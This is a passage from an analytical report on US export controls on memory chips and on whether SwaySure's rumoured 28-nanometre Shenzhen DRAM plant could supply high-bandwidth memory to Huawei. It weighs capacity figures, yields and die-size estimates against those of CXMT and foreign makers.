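Stacking chips can push memory over the density limit without making the cells smaller. At 28 nanometres, one square millimetre has room for about 213 million standard cells. If cells took up half of the chip, and wiring and control circuits the rest, a single chip would hold roughly 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre, below both versions of the limit. But BIS divides a stack's total capacity by its footprint, so a stack of eight such chips would hold about 0.8 gigabits per square millimetre, several times the limit.

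The via test covers such a chip even before anyone stacks it. A DRAM die with large, old-fashioned cells, which could otherwise fall outside the definition, meets it if the die has several thousand vias. A die with that many vias is only worth making for a stack, and BIS deliberately included it to prevent Chinese companies from producing HBM with older DRAM.

Suppliers need a licence to supply SwaySure whether or not these limits apply, because its Entity List entry already requires one. BIS exempted Footnote 5 companies from its general licence requirement for goods going to advanced-node fabs because that requirement would only duplicate the entry. The limits would matter more if an unlisted partner ran a plant for SwaySure. They also affect American engineers, because BIS has restricted Americans' support for advanced chip production in China since 2022.

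### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The same December rule restricted exports of finished HBM to China. Under a new code, 3A090.c, BIS controls any HBM stack that can move more than 2 gigabytes of data per second for each square millimetre of its area. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. Another foreign direct product rule can extend the control to foreign-made stacks, including those from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

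The control covers HBM shipped on its own. Once a manufacturer has packaged it with an AI processor, the separate limits on AI chips apply instead. Licence applications to supply HBM to companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial, while companies from elsewhere that operate in China can expect approval. Some American and allied firms can send less powerful HBM stacks to packaging plants in China without a licence if they account for the units.

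BIS said it wanted to slow China's production of advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. Its controls probably also made a domestic supplier much more valuable, because a Chinese company that could produce even mediocre HBM would have customers with few legal alternatives. The controls on via-etching and DRAM tools are meant to keep such a company from emerging.

### The position in late 2026

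TechRadar's July 2026 article still treated SwaySure as a listed company. The biggest change to the Entity List since SwaySure was listed came in September 2025, when BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations hold 50% or more. BIS then suspended this ownership rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, the rule has applied again since 10 November 2026.

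The extension could matter for the joint venture with Huawei that Mellor reported in July 2026. Both companies are on the list, so a venture in which they together held half the shares would fall under the restrictions even if it were not listed itself. The extension does not apply to SwaySure's owner, the Shenzhen city fund, which BIS did not list in December 2024. An unlisted sister company would not be covered just because the fund owned it too.

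SwaySure's access to Japanese and Dutch machines depends largely on those countries' governments. Japan put advanced chipmaking equipment, including immersion scanners, on its control list in July 2023, well before Footnote 5 existed. But an exporter that needs a licence may still get one, and the Japanese government does not have to share the US view of SwaySure.

The listing's effect also depends on what SwaySure bought beforehand. Until the listing, suppliers could sell it equipment for older kinds of DRAM without an Entity List licence, and afterwards it could keep what it had bought. It is unclear which foreign machines it acquired. Tsai and Li report that one of its fabs uses only SiCarrier tools. If they are right, that fab would be much less vulnerable to US controls. A fab with American machines could keep running them, but their makers would need a licence for each new part they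 supplied.

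## What the Shenzhen plant could make, and whether it could supply HBM

In July 2026 a claim spread that SwaySure, Huawei and the Chinese government were building a 12-inch DRAM plant in Shenzhen that would process 140,000 wafers a month and start with 28-nanometre chips. Commentators soon connected the plant to Huawei's need for HBM. The 28-nanometre figure matters more than the plant's size for what it could sell, though the size got most of the attention.

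### One post and an undated table

The story goes back to an 11 July post on X by the account Semiconductor Insider. Sohail reported it for the technology site Wccftech the same day. The site rated the rumour 55%, or "plausible" on its own scale, but gave it only one out of five for corroboration. DIGITIMES carried the story two days later in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026). *Huawei eying possible DRAM market entry* (Patrizio, 2026) linked to the same post on 16 July.

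Mellor instead cited Dan Nystedt of TriOrient Investments, who gave the same capacity and 28-nanometre figure. X numbers posts chronologically, and the number on Nystedt's post places it about three and a half days after the first post, so it may well repeat that post rather than be a second source.

Mellor also reproduced a table entry about SwaySure that people had been sharing on X. It describes the company as "currently constructing" a 12-inch line with 28-nanometre capability and a planned 140,000 wafers a month. The table's origin and date are unknown, and the passage Mellor translates does not mention Huawei. The figures could therefore come from an older profile of SwaySure that somebody linked to Huawei in July.

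The supposedly new hires support the same conclusion, since they match the 2022 appointments of Liu and Sakamoto. Mellor conflated the two men by describing Sakamoto as a former TSMC fab director.

An old plan can still be a real one, of course.

### What stands in Shenzhen

The best physical evidence is still the Financial Times's satellite pictures of Guanlan, where construction began in 2022. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* adds that the factories there share "the same distinctive style". The July reports give no address, so the plant they describe could be the one at Guanlan, begun four years earlier, or an extension of it.

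A finished building may hold a full set of machines or almost none. Equipment tenders, environmental permits or product samples would be much better evidence of what SwaySure's plant can make, but none seem to have become public.

A teardown, in which engineers open a product and examine its chips, would also help. The memory packages in Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra, a 2024 phone, carried no maker's name on the outside, but a TechInsights teardown still established that the flash storage was Chinese and the DRAM Korean. If SwaySure were supplying Huawei in quantity, somebody would probably find one of its chips eventually. *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the plans, and no firmer evidence appears to have come out.

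The plant's funding is also unexplained. The first phase of CXMT's original project, in 2016, had a budget of 18 billion yuan, more than three times SwaySure's registered capital. TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) says CXMT is now considering a second fab in Beijing and wants at least 60 billion yuan (US$8.9 billion) from a local development authority. TrendForce prints both sums in millions, which must be an error, since no DRAM fab costs so little. A plant for 140,000 wafers a month would need funding on roughly that scale. The only public figure large enough to cover it is the SIA's $30 billion estimate for Huawei's whole network.

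### A planned 140,000 wafers a month

The best current estimates for the established makers are the forecasts of end-of-2026 capacity in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Company | 12-inch wafers per month | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | Estimated capacity, end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | 595,000 | Estimated capacity, end of 2026 |
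| Micron | 385,000 | Estimated capacity, end of 2026 |
| CXMT | 350,000 | Estimated capacity, end of 2026 |
| SwaySure | 140,000 | Unconfirmed plan, no date |

Estimates like these vary a lot. Patrizio puts Samsung at about 500,000 and Micron at about 250,000, which would make the Shenzhen plan look larger by comparison.

Wafer capacity also overstates how much memory a weaker producer makes. Wang and colleagues estimate that in 2025 CXMT had about 13% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity but shipped only 9% of the bits. Older technology and lower yields (a smaller share of chips that work) both widen the gap.

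At 28 nanometres the gap would be even wider. A standard cell takes up 4,704 square nanometres, about 2.4 times as much as one at 18 nanometres. All else being equal, 140,000 wafers at 28 nanometres would hold as many bits as about 58,000 wafers at 18. That is less than 3% of the four established makers' combined wafer capacity, and much of their production is denser than 18 nanometres.

Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis, whom Patrizio interviewed, expects SwaySure to be able to make 8-gigabit chips at 28 nanometres with reasonable yields. He did not know how far along the project was, but guessed that sales would start in 2028. If the shortage lasts until then, he thinks the partners could reach 2–5% of the market by 2030. Reaching 5% looks hard with 28-nanometre chips alone, at least if market share is measured in bits.

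These products would be dated, since Elpida announced a 25-nanometre DRAM chip in 2011. An 8-gigabit chip holds one gigabyte, so a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory would need twelve of them. The chips would suit cars, wearables and network equipment better, roughly the market Tom's Hardware described for SwaySure in 2023.

### From a DRAM chip to an HBM stack

To make HBM, a manufacturer starts with DRAM dies designed for stacking. It etches thousands of narrow holes into each die, lines them with insulator and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias. It then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down its back until the copper shows. The remaining silicon is thinner than a human hair and cracks or bends easily.

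Next the manufacturer tests the dies, cuts the wafer, and stacks and bonds the good dies, aligning thousands of contacts at every layer. The base die at the bottom is a logic chip, so SwaySure could have it made by a foundry such as its sister company PXW. The finished stack must be tested again, at speed and while hot, because one bad layer can make the whole stack unusable.

Even CXMT, which already makes DRAM in volume, probably loses much of its output in these steps. Wang and colleagues model its eight-layer HBM3, a generation that the leading makers have since moved past. They assume that 35% of the DRAM dies pass their tests on the wafer and that 70% of the stacks then survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25%.

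The 70% figure implies that each of the eight layers succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work. Taller stacks are also harder to cool and keep flat. Wang and colleagues regard stacking as CXMT's main obstacle, because of problems including cracking, warping and faulty bonds.

SwaySure would first have to learn to make ordinary DRAM and then solve all of this, with poor access to foreign machines for etching vias and thinning wafers because of the US listing.

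### Huawei's own brand of HBM

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI processors, the Ascend 950 series, would use HBM of its own design. It scheduled the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, with 128 gigabytes of HiBL 1.0 memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter, with 144 gigabytes of HiZQ 2.0 memory and 4 terabytes per second. These figures are totals for each processor. The announcement described planned products and is not evidence of volume shipments. Huawei has not named the company that makes the DRAM dies.

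"Own design" can mean that Huawei designed the stack and its connection to the processor but bought the DRAM from another company. Huawei will present a research paper in February 2027 that gives some idea of its approach. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* says the paper describes a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines, built-in memory controllers and five layers of bonded wafers.

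Standard HBM3 has 1,024 data lines and HBM4 has 2,048. With more lines, each can run more slowly for the same total bandwidth, which could help a company that has to use older DRAM. For example, 4,096 lines running at only 2 gigabits per second each would carry about one terabyte per second. Wang and colleagues also expect custom designs to let Huawei and CXMT close their bandwidth gap.

A newcomer with poor yields would be a bad partner for bonding whole wafers, though. A manufacturer that stacks individual dies can discard the bad ones first, but one that bonds whole wafers can't. If 80% of the dies on each layer worked and the faults were random, only about 33% of five-layer stacks would have no bad dies, although spare circuits can rescue some of the rest.

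The best foreign memory is far ahead. At the same conference, Samsung will present a 48-gigabyte HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits per second per line. If it has the same 2,048 lines as HBM4, one stack would carry about 4.4 terabytes per second, more than Huawei announced for the entire 950DT.

### How big a 28-nanometre HBM die would be

Handy doubts that SwaySure could make HBM at 28 nanometres. A rough estimate of the die's size helps explain this doubt, but also shows why the idea is not absurd. SwaySure has not disclosed a die, so the estimate uses cell geometry and an assumed layout.

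A 16-gigabit die, a common size for HBM3, has about 17.2 billion cells. At 4,704 square nanometres each, they cover 81 square millimetres. If cells take up half of the die, it measures about 160 square millimetres. That share is probably too high for HBM, because vias and extra wiring also take up space. At 40%, the die would measure about 200 square millimetres.

HBM3 stacks from the leading makers contain 16-gigabit dies and measure roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, or about 120 square millimetres. SwaySure's die would be a third to two-thirds larger. It would cost more, because fewer dies fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. It would also use more power, because signals travel further and older circuits tend to need higher voltages. That extra power would become heat, which is a particular problem in a stack because the middle layers can't easily lose it.

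That would settle the matter for a buyer who can get better HBM, but it might not for Huawei. Suppose SwaySure made 160-square-millimetre dies and somehow matched CXMT's estimated yields. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 390 such dies, of which about 136 would work. Those would make 17 eight-layer stacks, of which 12 would survive assembly. They would hold about 190 gigabytes, enough for one and a half Ascend 950PR processors. Ten thousand wafers a month, a small part of the reported plan, would supply the memory capacity for about 15,000 processors a month.

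So neither die size nor wafer numbers rule SwaySure out as an HBM supplier. It is much less clear that its dies would be fast and cool enough, or that its yields would come close to CXMT's. A partial precedent is an early HBM stack that SK Hynix engineers presented in 2014, made with a 29-nanometre process. It held one gigabyte and moved 128 gigabytes per second, so matching the 950PR's memory capacity would take 128 such stacks. Engineers know much more about stacking now, but most of that knowledge is in South Korea and the United States.

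### Who could be making Huawei's dies

CXMT is the most likely Chinese source because it is the only candidate that demonstrably makes modern DRAM in volume. Most of its 2026 output uses its fourth-generation process, which Wang and colleagues compare to the leading makers' "1z" generation, far denser than 28 nanometres. They list Huawei as one of the few likely customers for CXMT's HBM. They estimate that CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers to HBM at the end of 2025, and expect that number to reach about 30,000 by the end of 2026. This evidence does not prove that HiBL or HiZQ contains CXMT's dies.

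Foreign HBM is the other serious possible source of memory for Huawei's processors. Chinese companies stockpiled it before the December 2024 controls, and Wang and colleagues believe that some still obtain HBM3 through third countries. One route is to import partly assembled modules, remove the memory and repackage it with a Chinese processor. Wang and colleagues also think Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. But Huawei could not easily turn finished foreign stacks into a custom product, because the maker has already bonded the layers and fixed the connections. Foreign HBM is therefore a more likely source for other Ascend processors than for the 950 series.

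XMC of Wuhan, which is on the Entity List as Wuhan Xinxin, may have a different role. Wccftech's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* relays a DIGITIMES report that Huawei was working on HBM with XMC and the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics. XMC had also disclosed a facility for 3,000 12-inch wafers. It is strong in wafer bonding, which fits the method in Huawei's paper. XMC could stack DRAM made by another company, so evidence that it is involved is not evidence against CXMT.

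The argument that SwaySure could supply HBM rests mostly on Huawei's likely desire for such a supplier. There is no known SwaySure die, with or without the through-silicon vias that HBM needs, and the company's reported process is poorly suited to making HBM. On current evidence, SwaySure is the least likely of the four possible suppliers.

### Whether SwaySure matters yet

The argument that SwaySure could supply HBM is that Huawei may not be able to rely on CXMT, which has other customers and good commercial reasons to neglect HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, at higher margins, and its share prospectus does not mention HBM. A supplier that Huawei controlled, or that the Shenzhen government ran for Huawei's benefit, could accept worse returns. TechRadar puts Samsung's lead over CXMT in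 HBM at three to four years, so Huawei has reason to back a second Chinese attempt.

The shortage also helps SwaySure, because high prices could let it sell even mediocre chips at a profit. China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise by 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues have seen steep price rises even for DDR4 and DDR3, the older types of memory that a 28-nanometre plant might make, and think supply could stay short until 2028.

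SwaySure could also help indirectly, by supplying ordinary DRAM to Chinese buyers so that CXMT could use more of its own wafers for HBM. This argument seems weak for now, because SwaySure's chips could replace only the simplest of CXMT's products, and CXMT's HBM production is limited more by low yields and stacking faults than by a lack of wafers. The argument would be stronger if CXMT fixed those problems while memory was still scarce.

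CXMT is pulling further ahead. According to DIGITIMES's *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*, it sped up construction and technology upgrades after its July share sale. Wang and colleagues expect it to add capacity for about 85,000 wafers a month in 2026 and another 70,000 in 2027, together more than SwaySure's entire reported plan.

Timing may be SwaySure's biggest commercial problem. If Handy's guess of 2028 is right, its first chips could arrive just as the shortage eases. It would then be selling an old generation of DRAM into a falling market. Shenzhen would have to be as patient as Hefei, whose city funds kept backing CXMT while it accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan.
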